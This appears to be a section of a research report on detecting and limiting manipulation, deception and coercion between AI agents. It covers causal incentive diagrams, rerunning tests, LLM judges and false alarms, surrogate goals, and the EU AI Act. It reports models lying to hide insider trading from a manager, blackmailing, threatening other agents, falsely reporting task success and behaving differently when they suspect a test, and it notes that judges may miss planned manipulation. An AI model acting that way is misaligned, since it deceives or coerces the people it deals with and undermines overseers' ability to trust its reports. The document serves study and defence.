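*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows how to examine a task before anyone has built an agent for it. The analyst draws a causal diagram and looks for a path from the agent's decision through some variable to the agent's payoff. If there is one, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive, meaning that it would gain by controlling that variable. The paper proves that the incentive cannot exist without such a path, and that whenever there is a path, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive.

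One example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Suppose the system earns the most reward by showing polarising posts, which the user clicks on 60 percent of the time. If the user instead held the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, they would click on the same polarising posts 40 percent of the time. The system therefore gains 20 percentage points by changing the user's opinions.

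The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made before the system influenced them. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but would still be rewarded for picking posts the user likes. This works only if the predictions reflect the user as they were before that influence. Training the model on clicks from users the system has already influenced would restore the incentive to change users' opinions.

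For the supplier's agent, the path runs from its message through the buyer's belief to the sale. An honest salesman has the same path, so the diagram cannot distinguish the two. The diagram is more useful for finding agents that have nothing to gain from influencing the buyer. An inspector that earns a fixed fee for each report has no such path, unless the supplier chooses the inspector and can replace one whose reports lose sales. An analyst who didn't know about that arrangement would miss the incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal structure and cannot measure how strong an incentive is. The method also covers only a single decision.

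### Rerunning the agent

An incentive is a property of a task, and a particular agent may or may not act on it. A tester can find out by changing one thing about the situation and running the agent again. For example, based on the formal definition of intention, which Starace and colleagues put into plain language, the tester can guarantee the outcome the agent may be seeking and see whether it then chooses differently.

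Suppose a tester gives the supplier's agent a faulty component to sell and runs 200 negotiations. The agent calls the component sound in 60 of the 100 negotiations where the buyer is still deciding, and in 10 of the 100 where the buyer has already signed a binding order. The 10 are probably mistakes or sales habits, but the 50 extra claims made to undecided buyers are evidence that the agent lies to get the sale.

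*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports a related test on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had used a secret tip about a merger and then had to answer whether it had received inside information. In some versions, the system's manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. Since a lie can mislead only someone who doesn't know the truth, this suggests that the models preferred to hide the tip partly to mislead the manager.

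The size of the effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A tester who used only one framing could have reported a large effect or almost none, depending on which they chose.

The study measured preferences from the scores that the models gave each possible answer, because a language model picks its words partly at random. In a separate check with simple factual records, about one in five answers was false in the cases where random selection could produce a false answer, sometimes even though the model had scored the true answer higher. One false statement is therefore weak evidence of a preference for lying, and a tester who cannot see the scores has to repeat the run many times.

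Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is not a reliable shortcut. In another of these experiments, models were told to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because nothing in the earlier exchange had fixed a choice. An agent's later account of why it made a claim could be invented in the same way.

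Testers can also vary the instructions. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares sellers given only a neutral task description with sellers told to be truthful, to lie, or to get a buyer to view a house at all costs. This helps separate the model's own tendency to deceive from the effects of an ambiguous task.

Any such change can alter more than the tester intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a new context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Once the buyer has signed, the supplier's agent might become more honest only because it is now playing an after-sales adviser. Guaranteeing the sale in several different ways would help rule this out. A more basic limit is that the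 tester needs a copy of the agent, and a buyer rarely has a copy of its supplier's agent.

### What the target can check

A buyer that cannot rerun the supplier's agent can still check the agent's claims against other sources. In Anthropic's experiment, the listener could catch the one liar among its four scouts this way. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that dropped a scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every scout and knowing exactly which one was lying, in four different scenarios.

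An agent that disagrees with the rest may know something they don't, so agents should not simply be more suspicious of dissenters. In the same report, Anthropic describes a "hidden profile" test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and these private facts together showed that the other option was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, while groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

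A rule of ignoring the agent that disagrees with the rest would help in the scout test but hurt in the hidden-profile test. Anthropic concludes that no single level of scepticism can fix both problems. However, a group also fails the hidden-profile test if an agent never mentions its private fact or drops it once the others seem to agree, so the result does not measure distrust alone.

The two tests suggest a better rule, under which a listener could discount sources that others contradict and still take new facts seriously. The lying scout contradicts the others about things they have also seen, whereas a dissenter in the hidden-profile test adds a fact that nobody else has. But an influencer that understood the rule would invent facts that no other source could contradict.

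### When behaviour fits no known pattern

A target with only one source can compare the speaker's behaviour with what it would expect. In their 2024 paper, Alon and colleagues designed such a check for the repeated money-dividing game in which a deceptive sender poses as a random one to get away with tiny offers. The check has four steps:

1. For each kind of sender it can imagine, the receiver simulates many games up to the current round.
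2. It asks whether the actual offers look typical of that kind. It can count how often each offer has appeared, or compress the sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A sequence that repeats the same offer compresses too well to look random.
3. It asks whether its total earnings fall within the range that this kind of sender would normally have given it.
4. It permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either test. If none is left, it rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

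Suppose the sender offers 0.3 and then 0.1 five times, and the receiver accepts every offer, earning 0.8 over six rounds. A random sender, which picks each offer from 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, would have given the receiver 3 on average, and 0.8 or less in only about one game in 590. Ordinary Bayesian updating misses how unlikely such a low total is because it uses only the probability of the exact sequence of offers.

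The receiver never works out what the sender is doing. Both sides lose if the receiver rejects every offer, so a sender that can foresee this response has a reason to avoid triggering it. In the simulations, deceptive senders still posed as random ones, but they had to vary their offers and pay more. With one group of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

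Under strict settings, the receiver also raised the alarm against senders that really were random, and lost money by rejecting their offers. Some settings more than halved its earnings against one of the deceptive senders. No setting was best against every opponent. The check flags anything unfamiliar, including a partner that is more generous than expected, so an alarm justifies a closer look but doesn't prove deception. The last step also requires a target that can do without the deal. A buyer that would close without its supplier's parts might detect the pattern and still have no credible response.

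### Judges that read transcripts

Most experiments on manipulation between AI agents rely on a judge, usually another language model, to label the transcripts. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how well two judges agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two judges that each flag a random 10 percent of transcripts will agree on about 82 percent of them, even though their kappa will be about 0.

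LLM judges do well on narrow questions when they are given the relevant facts. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.1's labels for lies reached a kappa of 0.82 against the consensus of two human annotators on 60 items. The humans still rejected 9 percent of the lies it reported.

Broader questions are harder, even for people. Smith and colleagues had 247 annotators check the AI grader's work on 300 conversations between influencers and targets. The annotators agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time on questions about a whole conversation, such as whether the influencer had tried to persuade (kappa 0.45). Two annotators reading the same conversation agreed with each other only 68 percent of the time (kappa 0.27). The annotators also rejected around a third of the passages that the grader had labelled as manipulation. In *CONSCIENTIA*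 (2026), a simulation of agents navigating New York, the three AI judges agreed much less about how susceptible an agent was to manipulation than about how directly it pursued its goal, since a detour the agent chose itself can look much like one that another agent caused.

The line between lying and misleading is particularly hard to draw. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had three models rate the honesty of bargaining agents in 640 negotiations. GPT-5.2 judged sellers to be lying outright in 3 percent of its ratings, compared with 13 percent for GLM 5.2 and 25 percent for Claude Fable 5. On a five-step scale, GPT-5.2 rated sellers running on GPT-5.2 about 0.3 points more honest than Fable did, but it was harsher than Fable on sellers running on some other models. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations without seeing the models' scores, and gave the same score as Fable 56 percent of the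 time and the same score as GPT-5.2 27 percent of the time.

Comparisons between agents were more reliable. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 each ranked 16 experiments by how honest the informed agents were, and the two rankings were almost identical. A judge may therefore be good enough to show that training made an agent less honest, but not to establish how often the agent lies.

How much deception a judge finds also depends on how much of the interaction it sees. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a judge with the full history found more deception than one that saw a single step. This makes sense for tactics that only show up over time, such as a promise in one message and a contradictory excuse ten messages later.

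### Claims that nobody can check

Smith and colleagues' grader counts a statement as false only if the scenario's documents contradict it. In their code-review setting, influencers told to deceive won approval in 48 percent of conversations with a false claim and in 44 percent of those without one. Most approvals without a false claim rested partly on claims about how the company ran the software, such as which traffic reached it. The influencer could not have known these things, but the reviewer repeated them as facts. A count of false claims would class these conversations as free of deception.

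A judge could instead check whether the agent had any basis for its claim. The judge would need a record of what the agent had seen, but wouldn't need to know whether the claim was true. This check would catch a supplier's agent that vouches for an inspection it has no report of, even if nobody can find out whether the inspection took place.

To detect truthful but misleading speech, a judge also has to ask what the listener would conclude, and whether the speaker knew something that would have changed that conclusion. For example, the supplier's agent has a basis for everything it says when it mentions 200 successful inspections, but it misleads the buyer by leaving out that this component had none.

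People can agree about such cases if they have clear categories. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled 600 scenarios using three categories: inventing facts, leaving out important risks, and masking problems with vague language. Their agreement on the models' responses (kappa) was 0.84 overall, but only 0.55 for scenarios about education. They also labelled the models' reasoning, which may have shown them what a response left out. A judge that sees only the messages would have more difficulty detecting such omissions.

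### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 percent of exchanges are manipulative, and a judge catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of honest exchanges. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Honest** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

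Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 percent. If researchers had tested the same judge on equal numbers of manipulative and honest exchanges, 95 percent of its alarms would have been correct. The judge is equally good in both cases, but here the honest exchanges outnumber the manipulative ones by 99 to 1.

The share of flagged exchanges also exaggerates how common manipulation is. Here it is 5.85 percent, almost six times the true rate. An overseer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

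(5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.01, or 1 percent.

But the corrected estimate is sensitive to the judge's false positive rate. If the judge actually flags 5.5 percent of honest exchanges, the same number of alarms implies that only 0.4 percent of all exchanges are manipulative.

A judge with a higher threshold for flagging manipulation raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had models judge assistants that were either helpful or instructed to steer simulated users towards bad decisions. Judges that answered yes or no almost never accused a helpful assistant, but missed 73 percent of the malicious ones. When judges instead scored manipulation from 0 to 10 and flagged any assistant scoring 2 or more, they missed 20 percent. Lowering a threshold usually adds false alarms, which matter far more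 in ordinary use, where malicious assistants are rarer than in the test.

Assistants that planned their approach in advance received lower manipulation scores and met less resistance from the simulated users. This suggests that judges may be most likely to miss the most effective manipulation, although the study was small and used old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

A second judge can recheck the alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. Two copies of one model would probably share many of their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Rerunning the agent under changed conditions is a more independent check, but doing this for every exchange would take a lot of compute, so it makes more sense to let a judge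 that uses little compute choose which exchanges to rerun.

### Spoken and unspoken threats

Coercion is usually easier to spot than deception because a threat has to reach the target to work, whereas a lie works only while the target doesn't recognise it. A transcript of explicit coercion therefore normally contains the threat. Smith and colleagues' annotators agreed more often about whether an influencer had made a threat (77 percent) than about whether it had tried to persuade (58 percent). The targets were also good at recognising coercion, and named it in most of their rejections.

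This advantage disappears when the target already knows what the influencer can do. A manager that has dismissed one worker may only have to ask the next one politely. The extorter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never announces its terms, and the subordinates of a king with unlimited access to a common pool reacted to the king's power before the king had used it. A judge that looks for threatening sentences will find none in any of these cases.

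Some pressure also looks like routine work. The Claude models in Smith and colleagues' tests almost never made threats, but in about a quarter of their coercion conversations they used a tool that could have bad consequences for the reviewer. They nearly always used it to record the pending review as an obstacle to the software's release, which might be pressure or just accurate bookkeeping. The grader also left out several tactics that could serve as veiled threats, including appeals to a higher authority, invented deadlines and blaming the target in advance for whatever goes wrong.

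The target's answer may not help detect coercion, since the targets in these tests never gave a threat as their reason for approving. Almost all the approvals that followed a threat came in the target's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the target, or that they may have let it give in to the threat without appearing to back down.

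A tester can separate these readings by removing the supplier's power over the buyer while keeping the wording the same. If the supplier's agent says only that it "values the wider relationship", the tester can rerun the exchange with a buyer that has a guaranteed second source for its other parts. If the buyer now refuses the component, the risk of losing those deliveries explains the earlier purchase. To find out whether the supplier's agent meant to exploit that risk, the tester would also have to remove the agent's control over deliveries and see whether it still mentions the relationship.

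### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model, like Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail scenario, resorts to blackmail 55 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 7 percent when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises 80 percent of test runs as tests, it will resort to blackmail in only about 17 percent of all test runs. This calculation may overstate the problem, because Opus 4 judged for itself whether each run was a test, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

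Smith and colleagues, who did not control for awareness, note that it might also make a model act with less restraint, if the model realises that nothing serious will follow. This may have happened when DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas. A tester therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a safety margin to the measured rate, because the true rate could be higher or lower.

Checking a model's reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested helps only if the model writes that suspicion down. Comparing two versions of a scenario may be somewhat more reliable, provided that both look equally realistic. But if the model recognises both as tests, the comparison shows only how it behaves when it believes it is being observed.

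## Limiting manipulation and coercion

Detection will miss some cases, so it also helps to reduce what influencers gain from manipulation and coercion. A remedy has to address the part of the target's decision-making that the influencer is exploiting. Every remedy also has drawbacks, and a badly chosen one can harm the target more than the behaviour it prevents.

### Refusing every threat

The simplest defence against threats is a policy of never giving in. In the earlier example, the supplier's agent demands 4 and threatens to withhold a delivery, which would cost the buyer 10 and the supplier 2. A supplier that knows the buyer always refuses can only lose by making this threat.

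The policy of refusing to pay fails against a supplier that doesn't know about it or makes threats regardless. Suppose every supplier would threaten a buyer known to pay, but a share *q* of them wouldn't threaten one known to refuse. The rest would threaten anyway and carry out the threat. Paying then costs the buyer 4 per supplier and refusing costs it 10(1 − *q*) on average, so refusing costs less only if the policy deters more than 60 percent of suppliers.

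A supplier may also have committed itself before it learned of the policy. In an online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that threatening a known refuser makes no sense, but that the influencer may have committed itself when it expected a different policy. One reader of the online essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* adds that the influencer has the same incentive as the target to be unconditionally firm.

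Some governments refuse to pay ransoms to deter kidnapping, but it is unclear whether this works. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* covers 45 years and reports that most research casts doubt on whether the American refusal to pay deters kidnapping, although one study concluded that paying would have led to more kidnappings. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* finds no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The harm to hostages from refusing is easier to see. Of 130 Westerners kidnapped by al-Qaeda and its affiliates, more than three quarters went free, but only two of the eight Americans did. These counts do not adjust for how many citizens of each country were within the kidnappers' reach. Kidnappers may also value publicity, in which case they can gain from a kidnapping even without a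 ransom.

A target that gives in some of the time loses less than one that always refuses. The essay describes one such strategy, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If two agents have 12 units to divide and one proposes to keep 7 and give away 5, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 6 units it would have got from an even split, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half.

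In the withheld delivery example, the buyer pays with probability *p*, so the supplier expects 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from its threat. This is negative when *p* is below one third. If the supplier threatens regardless, a buyer that pays just under a third of the time loses about 8 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by never paying.

To choose the right probability, the buyer needs to know what the supplier stands to lose. If the supplier loses only 1 by withholding the delivery, a buyer that pays a third of the time makes the threat profitable, with an expected gain of about 0.67. The essay advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. Repeated offers are another difficulty. A proposer could ask for 9 units out of 10, get them about half the time, and propose an even split whenever the first offer fails, which would give it an average of 7 units.

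An agent with a strict policy of refusing threats must also distinguish them from other unwelcome proposals. A lender that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is protecting its money, and an owner who dismissed this as a threat and stopped paying would lose the house. An influencer can exploit the distinction by making its threat look like a fixed fact, for instance by sending a representative with no authority to change the terms.

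### Surrogate goals

A target that cannot prevent threats may be able to make them less harmful. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) proposes that an owner give its agent an extra goal that the owner does not care about, in the hope that influencers will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to act as if Alice burning $100 of her own money would be just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way at the same cost to herself, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

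In the supplier case, the buyer's agent would treat the supplier burning 2 like a withheld delivery. Suppose the agent refuses a quarter of the time, and the supplier always carries out its threat. With the ordinary threat, the buyer loses 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 on average. With the surrogate threat to burn 2, it loses 0.75 × 4 = 3. The supplier gains 2.5 on average either way. The buyer still pays 4 in three cases out of four, and Baumann says explicitly that his proposal does not prevent this loss.

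Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another kind is an agreement to accept the result of a simulated conflict instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the agents do not have to agree on what a fair deal would be, and even very capable AI systems might fail to agree on that.

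### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can be made to treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario.

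They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** the model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model first decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten scenario.
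- **Three steps with a trained translator:** a model fine-tuned for rewriting carries out the second step.

In the three-step methods, each step runs in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the final decision is not told that the original threat was harmless. If it were told, it might be less likely to give in, and influencers would go back to threatening what the owner values.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the responses match, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuned models and more than 10 percent for prompted models that answered without reasoning first. Prompting also noticeably lowered Claude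 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 showed no such decline.

The models were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026, as the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers had to change the prompts to get more varied and sensible reactions to threats, because in early trials some models never gave in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Real negotiations also allow more than two answers, and it may be unclear which response to a burned banknote corresponds to, say, running a counter-campaign against hostile advertisements.

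The experiment shows that a model can respond in the required way, but not that an influencer would switch to the harmless threat, because nobody in it had to choose which threat to make.

### Would influencers accept the substitute?

An influencer will use the surrogate threat only if it believes the agent cares about the surrogate goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually judge what an agent values by its behaviour. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal spends nothing on that goal outside threats, as Oesterheld and colleagues wanted from their models, so its behaviour gives an influencer no reason to take the goal seriously. The agent could occasionally waste some money on the goal to show that it cares. A better solution would be to let others inspect the agent's instructions, if they can also confirm that the agent follows them.

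Baumann's second problem is private information. Suppose withholding the delivery costs the supplier anything from 1 to 3, and only the supplier knows how much. If the surrogate threat costs 2, suppliers with a cost below 2 will keep threatening the delivery. The buyer could attract nearly all of them by responding to a burned sum of just under 1, but this would make threats cheaper for the other suppliers too. A supplier whose cost is 3 would threaten the delivery only if it expected the buyer to refuse less than 57 percent of the time, but it would make the cheaper threat even if it expected the buyer to refuse up to about 80 percent of the time.

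A deeper objection is that surrogate goals undermine the behaviour they rely on. Once carrying out a threat no longer harms the buyer, its owner has a strong incentive to choose an agent that always refuses. A supplier that foresees this will threaten the delivery instead of the surrogate. Even if no owner chooses such an agent deliberately, tougher agents will spread if the companies using them do better, and it may be impossible to tell which of them would have been as tough without surrogate goals.

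The usual reply is that the owner should adopt the surrogate goal first and then leave all bargaining decisions to the agent, which treats the surrogate threat as a real loss. A human negotiator could work under a similar arrangement, with a fee that falls whenever the other side burns money. DiGiovanni proposes a condition that an influencer might insist on before taking part: the target must demand as much as it would have if the influencer had stayed out. He also considers a stricter condition, which would rule out an agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that the other side would not. Such an agent meets the first condition, even though the prospect of a safer conflict has made it demand more. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

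Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses this for agents that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. Under its assumptions, each agent does best by taking part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others. One assumption is that agents can verify how others would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. This is hard even for software agents, and few companies would let others inspect their negotiating agents this way.

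Some critics think that AI systems capable of serious conflict would work out how to use surrogate goals for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably would, but worries that early decisions could prevent them from doing so. For example, a rule that an AI system must never change its goals without human approval is generally sensible but could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human can respond. For now, surrogate goals seem best suited to isolated dealings in which both sides can inspect the agents and the owner cannot intervene afterwards.

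### Making claims checkable

Different remedies apply when the influencer's advantage is information. A supplier can let the buyer verify its claims, the law can require the supplier to disclose what it knows, or the buyer can consult other sources.

Verifiable claims work well in theory, because a buyer who sees no proof will assume the worst, which gives sellers of sound goods a reason to provide proof. The difficulty is often who pays for it. In the earlier example, where the price is 50 and 30 percent of components are sound, each side would gain an average of 15 per component from reliable inspection reports. An inspection that costs 20 is worth having because the joint gain is 30, but neither side would pay for it alone.

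A duty to disclose helps when the buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to hide, but a seller can escape it by not checking for problems. In the earlier case where the supplier inspects half of its components, it loses 15 of every 100 sales when it has to show its bad reports. If it stops inspecting, it has nothing to disclose, and the buyer, which starts out 70 percent confident in each component, buys everything again. The duty therefore has to require testing as well, which makes it more expensive.

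Competing sources help if their errors and interests differ. Two inspectors that each pass a faulty component 10 percent of the time will both pass it 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent. If both run on the same model, they could both pass it close to 10 percent of the time. A rival supplier has a reason to look for faults in the component, but also to invent them.

None of this reveals how much an agent would be willing to pay, but the rules of the deal can sometimes make it best for the agent to tell the truth about it. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so it is always best to bid what the item is worth to them.

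Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction of this type with two language models, 30 times each. One model bid its exact value every time. The other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only 3.3 percent of trials. The item still went to the right bidder in every trial. Rewarding honest bids therefore does not guarantee that agents will make them, though small deviations may do little harm.

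Albayaydh and Zhao also placed a program between bargaining agents to check each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. This made outcomes less variable with both models. Such a filter can stop an offer that breaks the rules, but it cannot verify a seller's claim about its costs.

### Reducing one agent's power over another

When an agent's power comes from its position, limiting that power requires changing the position. The supplier's original threat worked because losing the other deliveries would cost the buyer 30, more than the 10 it expected to lose on the component. If a backup source could replace most of those parts and cut that loss to 8, the buyer would do better to refuse. The backup saves the buyer 10 if the supplier then drops its threat, so it is worth some expense, such as placing small orders at a higher price to keep the backup source in business.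 The backup fails if the supplier can buy it out, or if both sources depend on the same shipping company.

An owner can also limit what its agent can do. If a sales agent has no control over deliveries, a buyer that knows this has no reason to take a threat to stop them seriously. In Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment, the agents could lock one another out only because each could revoke the others' access. Taking control of deliveries away from the sales agent slows work, because someone else must decide whether to stop deliveries to a customer that really has not paid. Limits on action also do not prevent bluffing. The coordinators in Manager Coercion Bench had no authority over Atlas, but several models threatened it anyway.

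Reputation can deter influencers that want to keep trading. If the supplier gains 4 from a threat, and the buyer's complaint has a 25 percent chance of losing it future business, the threat is unprofitable only if that business is worth more than 16. But if the supplier's agent can pay 1 to return under a new name, it will never lose more than 1. Reputation therefore depends on identities that are hard to replace. Coercers can also use complaints as threats, as they did with negative reviews in the scheduling test, so a marketplace that acts on complaints needs staff or a reliable judge to check them.

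Who can apply these remedies depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so none can impose a remedy on the rest. In the third, agents meet on open infrastructure without a central authority. A company that finds one of its agents coercing another can quickly remove the coercing agent's permissions, but on the open internet it can do little about someone else's agent except refuse to deal with it.

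### Changing the agents themselves

Owners can also change how their own agents behave, most easily by instructing them. In Manager Coercion Bench, an instruction not to coerce eliminated threats to Atlas's existence in all six models. Similar instructions did not end blackmail in Anthropic's email scenario, however, and many persuaders in Smith and colleagues' tests made false claims despite an instruction not to. A plain order not to threaten a colleague over a data file may be easier to follow than an order to be truthful while trying to win approval.

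Giving agents an easy way to report failure helps reduce lying. In Manager Coercion Bench, an honest way to say that the task had failed almost eliminated false reports of success from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pressure on the agent also mattered, at least for Gemini. Even without the honest option, Gemini's false reports fell from about two thirds of conversations to 5 of 30 when the researchers removed a warning that the model would lose the account if the task went undone, while Grok's hardly changed.

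The honest option remedies deceit but not coercion, because the models were still ready to threaten Atlas. The option may also lead agents to give up too early, but the benchmark could not test this because its task was impossible to complete.

Instructions and reporting options leave the agent's training as it was. A developer can also change the rewards, so that deceit does not pay. Suppose a lie earns a bargaining agent 10 more than an honest claim, and a judge flags 25 percent of lies but also 5 percent of honest claims. For honesty to earn more, the penalty for a flagged claim has to exceed

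10 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 50.

At that level, the agent loses an average of 2.5 for each honest claim, so it will keep quiet about any fact that gains it less than that. A stronger penalty makes the agent more cautious and less informative. Training against a judge also favours whatever the judge fails to flag, such as claims nobody can check or true statements that mislead. The developer would therefore have to test the trained agent with a different judge, preferably one that knows what the agent had seen.

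All these changes require the agent's owner to want them. A buyer can make its own agent honest and polite, but this doesn't affect the supplier's agent, and an honest agent may get the buyer worse prices.

### Abilities that help and harm

Agents can use binding commitments and accurate predictions of one another to cooperate as well as to coerce, so removing these abilities for safety could also make cooperation harder. For example, an agent that can commit itself can play the prisoner's dilemma with the rule "I will cooperate if and only if you have committed to this same rule". If the other agent adopts the rule too, both cooperate, and neither can exploit the other.

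DiGiovanni shows how the ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In one example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either can see what the other has done, so their demands add up to 120 percent. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but an agent known to back down invites higher demands. DiGiovanni therefore wants researchers to develop cooperative forms of commitment ahead of other forms.

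It is hard to separate threats from ordinary offers. A developer could let its agent offer refunds but forbid it to announce penalties for refusing. That rule might also prevent an ordinary sale, in which the seller keeps the goods until the buyer pays. Letting agents read each other's instructions can also both limit coercion and aid it. A supplier that can read the instructions of the buyer's agent can confirm that a surrogate goal is real, but a buyer that can read the supplier's instructions can also confirm that a threat is real.

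The ability to model others is just as hard to do without. An agent that can work out what another believes can plant false evidence, as the deceptive fruit buyer did. It can also see which facts the other is missing and supply them, or notice that someone is planting evidence. A company that removed this ability from its own agents would leave them exposed to manipulation by everyone else's agents. It makes more sense to keep the ability and test what agents do with it when no one has asked them to use it.

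### Rules in force

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour in a harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

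The first ban covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. A regulator can therefore act on the effect and avoid part of the argument about what a machine intends. The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably, so a chatbot that talks many people into slightly overpriced purchases might fall outside it.

Both bans protect people, so they probably do not apply if the supplier's agent deceives a buyer's agent that can place orders by itself. A company has lost money, but the deception has not distorted any person's behaviour. The case for applying the bans is stronger if the buyer's agent repeats the false claim to a manager, who then approves the order. Open threats fit the wording of the first ban less easily than deception does, because a target that gives in to a threat may be fully informed.

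The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks, which are harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation in terms of its effects on human behaviour and beliefs, especially those of large populations and important decision-makers. A separate list of tendencies for developers to consider is more relevant to manipulation between agents, as it includes colluding and coming into conflict with other AI systems, but the code sets no limit on how much one agent may deceive or threaten another.

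AI companies' safety frameworks differ in how they treat manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, aimed at models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Both companies were concerned with influence on people.

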